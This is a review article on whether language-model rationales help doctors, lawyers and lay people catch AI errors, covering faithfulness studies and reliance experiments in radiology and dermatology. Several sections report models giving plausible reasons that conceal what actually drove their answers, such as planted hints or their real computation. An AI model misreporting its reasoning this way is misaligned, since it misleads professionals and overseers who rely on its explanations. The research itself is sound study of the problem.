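# Language model rationales in medicine, law and auditing: effects on error detection, accountability and checking

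## What a rationale is, and how its effect on a professional is measured

Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to write answers to questions. When doctors, lawyers and auditors consult them about diagnoses, contracts and accounts, the reply is usually an answer with some paragraphs of reasons, called the rationale. The professional has to accept or reject the answer, often with little besides the rationale to judge it by, but a model can also write an orderly rationale for a wrong answer.

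One question in a bank of American medical licensing questions describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart where there should be two. The findings point to DiGeorge syndrome, caused by a missing piece of chromosome 22, and the expected laboratory result is a low level of parathyroid hormone. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave the question to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for an answer with step-by-step reasoning and key clinical factors. The model chose the right option. They then had the question reworded, with what they regard as the same clinical content, and the model chose a missing piece of chromosome 5. That answer is wrong but plausible, because the chromosome 5 disorder also causes distinctive facial features and sometimes a heart defect. A doctor who saw only the second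 reply would have had no sign that a different wording produced a different diagnosis.

### The terms

Many researchers call a rationale an explanation. A rationale that runs step by step and ends in the answer is a chain-of-thought explanation, named after a technique. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this technique often improves answers because it splits a problem into smaller ones. Researchers also use "explanation" for highlights, which mark the words in the input that most affected the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates these from written explanations.

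A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true, and faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the model's answer. Sun warns that a readable, persuasive explanation can still misreport the decision process. Neither quality guarantees that the answer is correct. If a model misreads a blood result and its rationale cites the misread value, the rationale is faithful but the answer is wrong. Such a rationale is still very useful, because the doctor can check the value against the blood result.

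Rationales also rely on sources. A fabrication is a source, quotation or fact that does not exist, such as the invented cases that have turned up in court filings. Misgrounding means citing a real source for a claim it does not support. Many professional tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model searches a document collection and answers from what it finds, with citations. This makes fabrication less likely, but misgrounding can still occur because an answer may cite sources that look relevant without reflecting their content. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) set out to study this risk in dermatologists.

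Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Automation bias is accepting automated advice without the scrutiny the evidence calls for. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, count it among the causes of over-reliance, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who checks a wrong answer carefully and still accepts it has over-relied without automation bias. Accepting a right answer without enough scrutiny shows the bias, but it isn't over-reliance because the advice was right.

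### Why the stated reasons need not be the real ones

Barez and colleagues argue that the conclusion of a faithful rationale must depend on the stated steps, so that altering a step can alter the conclusion. The rationale must also include every factor that was causally important, though it need not list every internal operation. They would also like the reasoning to be sound, but they relax this condition because a model can accurately report bad reasoning. In their example of an unfaithful rationale, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres. If someone inserts the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the question, the model may work correctly through Pythagoras, write 32 at the last step, and never mention the line it copied.

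A model's rationale may not describe how it reached its answer, because the rationale is more output text, which the model can produce without inspecting how the answer came about. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers traced the internal operations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The researchers found ordinary addition running alongside something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked the model for its method, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

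The gap between a model's explanation and what caused its answer can be wide on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered between 86% and 92% of them correctly. They then added a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". ChatGPT chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time. ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did, and instead gave medical reasons for answers that the hint had usually caused.

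Barez and colleagues relay a caution that tests that use explicit hints can overstate unfaithfulness, and such a hint would be unusual in a patient's notes. However, a referral letter with the wrong diagnosis in its first line is similar to an explicit hint.

Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out, one at a time, the passages of the question that the models had quoted to support their reasoning. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on six models and 150 questions, and found that 23.3% of the cited clinical concepts changed the answer when removed. In the newborn's case, removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features or the mother's substance use, which the model had also listed, did not.

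If three findings all point to one disease, deleting one should not change the answer, because the other two still support it. This probably explains part of what Bolla and colleagues call a paradox: cited concepts mattered less when the answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%).

A rationale is harder to excuse when it omits a fact that influenced the answer. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues altered the facts of an exam question to see which ones changed the answer. Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental status on arrival, although it had the largest effect on Claude's choices, 0.32 on the researchers' scale compared with 0.10 for the next factor.

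Legal rationales cite an authority, which looks like a safeguard. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on that authority. In the paper's example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The facts suggest a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but do not obviously engage Article 3, which bans torture. A model that applies the article should therefore change its verdict when the question names Article 3 instead of Article 8. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, named the right authority in 67% to 100% of answers across four sets of legal questions. But in the human-rights and US Supreme Court cases, swapping the authority changed the verdict only 30% to 77% of the time.

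Two articles can lead to the same verdict for good reasons, and swapping them also changes the question, so the cases in which the correct answers differ give clearer figures. For confidentiality agreements, there were twelve such cases per model. The verdict changed in 50% to 67% of them, whereas a model that followed the clause would have changed it every time. The samples are small, and the models are older and mostly much smaller than the best available in late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to those newer models. Still, the result is evidence against treating a correctly named statute as proof that the model applied it.

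Reading a rationale more closely will not necessarily reveal that the model never saw the evidence it describes. *MIRAGE* (2026) trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On unseen test questions, the model outscored all the leading models that can process images, and it wrote the same kind of visual explanation about X-rays it had never received.

### Three comparisons

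Measuring how a rationale affects its reader requires experiments on people, because its faithfulness alone does not determine the effect. A doctor may be able to check a laboratory value quoted in an unfaithful rationale, or may not read a faithful one at all. The experiments make three different comparisons.

Some studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%. A result like this measures the effect of the tool as a whole and doesn't separate the effects of the answer, the rationale and the physician's skill at asking questions.

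Other experiments compare people's performance with right and wrong advice. Sánchez describes studies in which the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. This comparison shows how much people depend on the advice, but it can't show the effect of a rationale unless some suggestions come with one and others don't. The cases a model gets wrong may also be hard for people, so their accuracy might have fallen even without the wrong advice. Careful experimenters therefore plant the errors, or show different participants right and wrong advice on the same case.

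To measure the effect of a rationale, an experimenter has to give everyone the same advice but show the reasons to only some of them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did this with 240 lay people who judged used-car prices, using an AI that was right 75% of the time. The written explanations made people's decisions more accurate on average by making them more willing to follow the advice, whether or not it was right. This can improve accuracy when the advice is usually right. Judging used-car prices is very different from practising medicine, but only this design can separate the effect of the reasons from that of the advice. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance and explanations added no further improvement.

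Even a same-advice experiment misleads if it reports only an average. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that a better average with explanations may mean that people judged the advice better, or that the explanations led them to blindly trust an AI that was mostly right. The second is plausible for written rationales in particular, because *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible-sounding ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Experiments therefore need to report the rationale's effect separately for correct and incorrect advice.

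### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

A person who agrees with correct AI advice may have reached the same answer without it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask for an unaided first answer and count only cases where that answer differed from the AI's and one of the two was right. This gives two measures.

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
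- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both should be as close to 100% as possible. The invented figures below show why both are needed. A professional answers 100 cases, sees advice that is right in 80 of them, and answers again. The last two columns compare the same advice without and with a rationale.

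| First answer and advice | Cases | Finally right, advice alone | Finally right, advice with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional right, AI right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Professional wrong, AI right | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Professional right, AI wrong | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Professional wrong, AI wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | 68 | 73 |

The rationale raises accuracy from 68% to 73%. Relative AI reliance rises from 16 in 40 (40%) to 24 in 40 (60%), while relative self-reliance falls from 12 in 15 (80%) to 9 in 15 (60%). The professional corrects eight more errors but abandons three more right answers, for a net gain of five.

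Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice that was right on half of the reviews. Explaining the advice with highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, each figure had a standard error of about three points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss. Because the explanations were highlights, the result provides little evidence about written reasons.

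Both measures require a human-first procedure, in which the professional commits to an answer before seeing the advice. In an AI-first procedure, the advice comes first, so nobody can tell what the professional would have answered alone. Committing to an answer may make people harder to sway, in which case human-first experiments would understate over-reliance in AI-first work. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, but 20 of them studied novices, and there is no agreement yet on which measures to use.

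### When a rationale raises average accuracy

Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. Where it is right, adding a rationale raises the professional's accuracy by *a* percentage points. Where it is wrong, the rationale lowers accuracy by *b* points. The average change is

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*

which is positive when *p*(*a* + *b*) is greater than *b*, that is, when

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

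In the invented table, *a* is 8 cases in 80, or 10 points, and *b* is 3 cases in 20, or 15 points. The break-even share is therefore 15/25, or 60%. The AI is right 80% of the time, so the rationale raises average accuracy. If the AI were right only half the time, the same rationale would lower average accuracy by 2.5 points. In the used-car experiment, the explanations raised average accuracy with an AI that was right 75% of the time, so the break-even share was below 75%. If a rationale helps people catch errors, *b* is negative and there is no trade-off.

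The formula also shows why results from novices may not transfer to experts. Suppose a rationale raises relative AI reliance by 20 points and lowers relative self-reliance by 20 points, and the professional using it is right 90% of the time unaided, whether or not the AI is right. Few of the professional's first answers are wrong, so *a* is only 2 points, while *b* is 18. The AI now has to be right more than 90% of the time for the rationale to help. In this simple case the threshold equals the professional's own accuracy, so a merely persuasive rationale is less useful to better professionals.

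Average accuracy counts all errors equally, but in most professions some errors do more harm than others. Schemmer and colleagues imagine a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer but changes their mind because of wrong advice. Suppose each right answer abandoned in the table is of this kind and does four times as much harm as each corrected error prevents. The eight corrections then count for 8 and the three losses for 12, so the rationale does net harm even though accuracy rises by five points. If one lost answer weighs *k* times as much as one correction, the threshold becomes *kb* / (*a* + *kb*), which here is 60/70, or about 86%.

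*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes such weights by scoring reliance in payoffs instead of by how often people accept advice. It also measures two losses separately, one from relying on the AI too much or too little overall and one from failing to tell good advice from bad. In its reanalysis of an earlier experiment, people who saw heatmap explanations and people who saw the model's accuracy did about equally well on the overall level of reliance, but those who saw the accuracy were better at recognizing when to follow the AI.

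## Radiologists shown three formats of a model's advice

Most experiments on appropriate reliance have tested novices. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 licensed US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients, for a total of 2,020 answers. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a public quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The original quiz is multiple choice, but the researchers asked radiologists for a diagnosis in their own words and gave credit only for fully correct answers.

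The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The other groups saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, with any errors left in. One group of 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (the "bare diagnosis" below), another of 30 saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis), and the last, of 23, saw a chain-of-thought explanation.

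### One patient in three formats

A 59-year-old woman came to an emergency department with four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormal vertebrae. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye's middle layer.

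The plain prompt was "Diagnose the patient." Spitzer and colleagues show that GPT-4 replied with three short paragraphs that mentioned the eye mass and the signs of spread, and ended with a diagnosis of metastatic cancer, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma" (a form of uveal melanoma). Even this "bare" reply therefore contained some reasons. Such replies averaged 63 words and the chain-of-thought explanations averaged 189, so the experiment is closer to comparing a brief rationale with a full one than to comparing advice with and without reasons.

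When the prompt asked for a list of diagnoses with explanations, GPT-4 put metastatic carcinoma first, then lymphoma, then non-cancerous inflammation of the eye socket, then sarcoma and then sarcoidosis. It explained in a sentence or two why each one did or didn't fit, and did not list melanoma.

When the prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model correctly diagnosed metastatic ocular melanoma. Its explanation covered the symptoms, the scans, the spread to other organs and the long history of blindness, all of which a radiologist could check against the case. One step, headed "Pathological Confirmation", did not support the diagnosis, because it cited the removal of the eye and the case gave no laboratory result.

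### The gains in accuracy

Only the chain-of-thought group did clearly better than the radiologists without AI.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis and no AI | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list and no AI | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Chain-of-thought and no AI | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Chain-of-thought and bare diagnosis | 7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
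| Chain-of-thought and ranked list | 9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |

Over 20 cases, a gain of 12.2 percentage points is between two and three extra correct diagnoses, and a gain of 7.2 points is between one and two. Only the 7.2-point gain is evidence about the rationale's effect, and the lower end of its interval is close to zero.

The advantage over the bare diagnosis is also less stable than the gain over no AI. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar traits, the gain over no AI rose to 15.1 points. They report the advantage over the bare diagnosis as 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9, but the paper gives the same numbers for a different comparison one sentence earlier, so one of the two may be an error. Adjusting for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers cut the advantage to 2.5 points. That adjustment may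 be too harsh, since chain-of-thought explanations are longer by nature.

### Whether the explanations exposed errors

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in the model's output. LMU Munich, where several of them work, makes the same point in its press release *Medical diagnoses* (2026) and adds that short answers can lead to misplaced confidence.

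To test this, one can look at how often the radiologists' answers matched the model's diagnosis, which the paper calls adherence.

| GPT-4's output | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list (first item) | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
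| Diagnosis and explanation both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the model's advice was entirely wrong, radiologists followed it as often with a chain of thought as with a bare diagnosis. The claim that chain-of-thought advice helps radiologists catch errors therefore holds only in comparison with the ranked list. The paper's results section includes this comparison, but its abstract and the press release state the claim without it.

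The bottom row is based on small numbers. The group sizes and percentages imply 28 of 92 answers with chain-of-thought, from four cases, and 22 of 72 with the bare diagnosis, from three cases. The difference is uncertain by at least 14 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The procedure was also AI-first, so nobody can calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

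The published rates show that the whole 7.2-point advantage came from cases where the model was right. The bare diagnosis was right in 15 of the 20 cases, and about 89% of the radiologists' answers in those cases agreed with it, so these correct answers made up 66.7% of all the group's answers. With chain-of-thought, the model was right in 16 cases and about 92% of the answers in those cases agreed with it, which made up 73.9% of the group's answers. The cases where the model was wrong added about the same amount to both groups' scores, although the chain-of-thought group had one fewer of them.

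Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outscored every group of radiologists, so the chain-of-thought group must have averaged below the model's 80%. Agreeing with right advice accounted for 73.9 points of that group's average, which leaves at most about 6 of the 20 points available from the four cases with wrong advice. Across all answers to those four cases, the radiologists rejected the model's diagnosis about 70% of the time but gave the correct one less than a third of the time.

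Radiologists in the chain-of-thought group accepted correct diagnoses about equally often whether the explanation was right (90.8%) or wrong (94.0%). According to the paper, the correctness of the explanation had limited impact on adherence. If the radiologists had been checking the reasoning step by step, errors in it should have made them more hesitant. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the case and sensibly ignored the flawed step, but then they were not relying on the steps.

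Two other chest imaging studies give more reason for concern. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that 85 healthcare practitioners who read chest X-rays with an imperfect AI relied too much on its written explanations. In a more recent experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers reviewed 100 chest cases. When rationales were better, readers were less likely to reject correct suggestions, but their odds of accepting incorrect ones were 1.71 times as high. In one case, the model mistook a tumour of the lung's lining for a synovial sarcoma, and four of five readers accepted its persuasive rationale. More expert readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Rationale quality varied with the case, however, so the errors that came with good rationales may simply have been harder to spot.

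### A prompt that also changed the answers

The prompts in the radiology experiment changed the model's diagnoses as well as its explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and in 75% with the plain prompt. When it gave a ranked list, its first diagnosis was right in 65%. The chain-of-thought group therefore had more accurate advice, whether or not its members read the reasons. Such differences between prompts are common, and *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* describes the same effect on radiology quiz cases.

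This could have a large effect. If radiologists follow correct advice about nine times in ten, correct advice on one more case out of 20 can raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis. Correct advice on three more cases could add up to 13.5 points, more than the whole 9.7-point advantage over the list. These are upper limits because some radiologists would have got those cases right anyway, and the list often included the correct diagnosis further down.

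Spitzer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the model's accuracy between the plain and chain-of-thought prompts. That result is relevant to which prompt works better in general, but it doesn't remove the problem here, because everyone in a group saw advice on the same 20 cases, and one group's advice was right more often.

Their main reply is a regression that adjusts for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Chain-of-thought still did better than the bare diagnosis, with a coefficient of 0.504 on the log-odds scale (interval 0.094 to 0.914), which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7. That would raise a radiologist's 75% chance of being right to about 83%. Compared with the list, the coefficient for chain-of-thought was 1.014.

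The adjusted figure is the best evidence that format mattered apart from accuracy. However, adjusting for whether the advice was right doesn't adjust for how hard the case was. A case that GPT-4 got right with every prompt was probably also easier for people than one it got right only by working through steps. The figure also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it can't show that the radiologists caught more errors.

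Spitzer and colleagues also analysed just the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats, or wrong in all three. In these cases, accuracy was 94.0% with chain-of-thought, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. Chain-of-thought had no significant advantage. They argue that this check leaves out the cases where the model's support made more difference to the radiologists.

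The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, so the check could easily have missed a real effect. But in the excluded cases the formats differed in what they got right, so a gain there could come from the better diagnosis rather than the format. Because scores were 94% to 96%, the advice was also probably wrong in few of the cases. The check therefore provides almost no evidence about whether explanations help radiologists catch errors.

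Spitzer and colleagues also defend the varying accuracy as intentional, because a hospital that changes its prompt will change both the answers and the explanations. This argument is reasonable for a hospital choosing a prompt, and the 7.2 points are the relevant estimate for that choice. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers could have generated the chain-of-thought advice once and shown one group only its final diagnosis.

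### Why radiologists may have followed the wrong list

Radiologists shown a list of possible diagnoses gave the first one in 80.0% of answers when both it and its explanation were wrong, and in 63.3% when only the diagnosis was wrong. This is surprising because doctors use such lists, called differential diagnoses, to avoid settling on one answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues had expected that a list might encourage radiologists to consider alternatives.

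The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses may look complete. They draw on research by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, who found that people shown a fault tree, a diagram that branches into the possible causes of a failure, tend to underestimate how much is missing from it. Similarly, a radiologist reading about the woman's eye might compare carcinoma with lymphoma and sarcoma and never think of melanoma. This is a conjecture, because the researchers did not vary the number of diagnoses listed or ask radiologists which others they had considered.

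They also suggest that the list gave no explicit reasoning for its options, but each diagnosis in their example has a reason, and they describe the format as a list with short justifications. The lists were slightly longer than the chain-of-thought explanations, so a lack of text is unlikely to be the cause.

The reasons might even have made the list more persuasive. Four of the five entries explained why a rival diagnosis fitted less well, which resembles what a careful radiologist would do before choosing. A reader could easily feel that somebody had already considered the alternatives. This too is conjecture, and testing it would require comparing the same list with and without its reasons.

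A more mundane explanation is that the formats contained different errors. The first-listed diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, while the chain-of-thought diagnosis was wrong in four. The additional errors may have been more tempting, such as "metastatic carcinoma" for a patient whose cancer has plainly spread. In three of the seven cases, radiologists shown the list could also see the correct diagnosis in second place. Comparing the formats only on cases where all three gave the same wrong diagnosis would help separate these possibilities.

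Spitzer and colleagues propose that ranked lists may suit more accurate models, since over-reliance would do less damage. But across all cases where the model was right, radiologists did not follow its advice more often when it came as a ranked list than in the other formats, so accuracy alone would not give the list an advantage.

### An older model and short cases

The experiment used an early-2024 version of GPT-4. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* later found that every newer model in its comparison outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on Japan's radiology board examination. The best, OpenAI's o3, answered 72% of questions correctly with the images and 67% without them. Better models should make fewer errors, and the gap between prompts may shrink, as Spitzer and colleagues note. An experiment with GPT-4 cannot show whether the remaining errors would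 be easier or harder to notice.

The paper dates the fieldwork to November and December 2025, but this must be wrong, because a preprint, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, reported the same results in March 2025.

The cases were also vignettes, short written summaries with selected images. In the example, the text described the mass in the eye socket and the spread to other organs, so a radiologist could check much of the explanation by rereading a paragraph. In a hospital, checking a reported finding may mean searching through a full scan and earlier records. The radiologists were not treating patients, and the researchers did not measure how much harm each wrong diagnosis would have caused.

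Radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, even though their accuracy differed between formats, so a hospital could not rely on user satisfaction to choose one. The benefit may not carry over to other doctors. The news site DHInsights reported that a language model's explanations were not particularly helpful for improving accuracy in a study of skin diagnosis that included family doctors.

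## Skin diagnoses explained to physicians, students and the public

The skin study with the family doctors allows a comparison between people with different amounts of training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave AI advice about photographs of skin to 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The figures below come from the preprint, and the main ones match those DHInsights reported from the journal version.

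### One diagnosis presented in four ways

The researchers trained image classifiers, programs that label pictures, to make the diagnoses. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four presentations. One group saw the diagnosis with only the classifier's confidence. The other groups saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the classifier, a few similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

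This design avoids the main problem with the radiology experiment, in which each prompt changed the diagnoses as well as the reasons. Here GPT-4V received the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and had to justify that diagnosis in short bullet points. The prompt allowed it to list only criteria it was certain of, which left no room for disagreement. Such an explanation can be faithful to the classifier's reasoning only by coincidence, because a different model wrote it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident.

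The researchers also varied whether participants first answered before or after seeing the AI's advice. Human-first participants answered without the advice, then answered again after seeing it. AI-first participants had the advice for their first answer, then reviewed that answer without it. The gains and losses below come from the human-first group.

### Larger gains and larger losses for the public

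Lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from an ordinary mole. They first took a short lesson on the usual warning signs, such as asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours. Each person then judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them.

One photograph showed an unusual-looking but benign mole that the classifier had called a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented features, but often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. The lesson had taught lay people to look for the same signs that the explanation listed, so they could look back at the mole, see that it was a little lopsided, and conclude that the AI was right.

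The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unaided answer to the final one.

| Presentation | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all cases | Physicians, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

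Among lay people, the written explanation produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own, so right advice could add at most about 30 points, while wrong advice could take away about 70. The losses exceed the gains in every row, but because of this difference in room for change, they don't show that wrong advice was more persuasive than right advice. If lay people's unaided accuracy was the same whether or not the AI was right, the written explanation raised relative AI reliance from roughly 28% to 44% and lowered relative self-reliance from roughly 79% to 70%.

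Compared with the AI's prediction alone, a written explanation widened the gap between lay people's results with right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). Neither the extra gain from right advice nor the extra loss from wrong advice was statistically significant by itself. The experiment therefore supports the claim that written explanations made lay people more dependent on the AI, but its estimate of the harm from wrong advice is imprecise.

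Lay people also seemed not to notice when a written explanation was poor. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation scored badly, people gained about 9 points more from a written explanation than from similar images, and about 11 points more than from a heat map. When the AI was right and the explanation scored well, there was no clear difference between the formats. Apparently, poor written explanations didn't put people off correct advice the way poor heat maps did.

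Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent narrative feels like understanding, while a heat map takes effort to interpret. This may be right, but GPT-4V's bullet points barely formed a narrative. They also suggest that a phrase such as "irregular border" may change how a person sees an ambiguous picture. This explanation fits the lopsided mole better, but the experiment didn't test either idea.

### How accurate the AI has to be

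Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right (*a*) and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong (*b*). By the break-even formula from the first section, the explanation therefore raises average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5/11.3). The AI was right 83% of the time, so the explanation raised average accuracy by 2.9 points. With an AI that was right only half the time, it would have lowered average accuracy by just under a point.

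Both estimates are imprecise, and the 2.9-point benefit could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). The data are easily compatible with a true extra gain of 2 points and a true extra loss of 9, which would put the threshold at 82%, almost exactly the AI's accuracy.

At 83% accuracy, the explanation does net harm if losing a right answer does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as gaining one does good. That ratio is realistic for skin cancer. AI advice as a whole raised lay people's accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Most of the people it helped were spared needless worry, whereas someone talked out of a correct suspicion of melanoma may delay treatment. Xu and colleagues do not report the explanation's own effect on melanomas, so it is unknown how many of the right answers lost were correct suspicions of melanoma.

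People who photograph a mole and ask a chatbot may get worse advice than these participants did. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 lesions that doctors had biopsied. Each model chose the right diagnosis from six options for 42% of the lesions, while an old image classifier, retrained on skin photographs, did so for 62%. Both language models mistook one melanoma on an ear for a harmless warty growth and said the patient could be discharged. The 42% isn't directly comparable with the 58% threshold, because Lynch's task had six options instead of two and the lesions were unusually hard to diagnose. Still, the result suggests that when a chatbot explains a skin lesion, its diagnosis will often be wrong.

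### Physicians gained least from written explanations

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs, mostly of eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea and a skin lymphoma that can look like a rash. They had to name up to three diagnoses in their own words, without knowing the patient's history or being able to examine the patient. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

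Without AI advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Ranked by gain, the four ways of presenting the advice fell in exactly the opposite order to that for lay people. Physicians gained 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with the written explanation. This 8.1-point difference was not significant, with an interval running from a 20.7-point disadvantage for the explanation to a 4.4-point advantage. Zewe (2026) reported in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. This is true of the averages, but a difference this uncertain is weak grounds for withholding explanations from physicians.

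Explanations helped slightly in a group with more expertise in skin disease. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared 76 dermatologists' performance with and without explanations of the AI's predictions. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless lesions, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (*p* = 0.013). The system specialised in melanoma, so this is only indirect evidence about language models, but it does count against a simple rule that explanations stop helping skilled readers.

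Written explanations may have given the physicians a better sense of when they were right. Their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy without AI (a correlation of 0.08), but the correlation was 0.49 with written explanations. This could be valuable in practice, because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient or order a biopsy.

This result calls for caution because the comparison is with no AI, so some of the improvement may come from the advice rather than the reasons. The unaided correlation was also bound to be low, because nearly everyone was nearly always wrong and accuracy therefore varied too little to correlate strongly with confidence. Xu and colleagues also compared written explanations with the other presentations on cases where the AI was wrong, and again found that confidence matched accuracy better with written explanations. This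 comparison tests the explanation more directly, but each physician saw only two or three such cases. The *p*-value for the 0.49 correlation implies about 26 data points, presumably one per physician.

### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient when the AI was wrong, because the estimated changes in their accuracy ranged from zero to a gain of 2.1 points and none was significant. Zewe quotes Xu as explaining that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, "so a bad explanation gets caught".

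The result doesn't establish this, because physicians can lose accuracy to wrong advice only by giving up right answers, and these physicians had few to give up. If they had abandoned about 30% of their right answers after a wrong written explanation, as the lay people did, their accuracy would have fallen by about 3.5 points from 11.5%. With about 26 physicians in the group, each seeing two or three wrong predictions, only seven or eight right answers in total could have been lost. The true number was probably lower, since the photographs the classifier got wrong may have been harder for physicians too.

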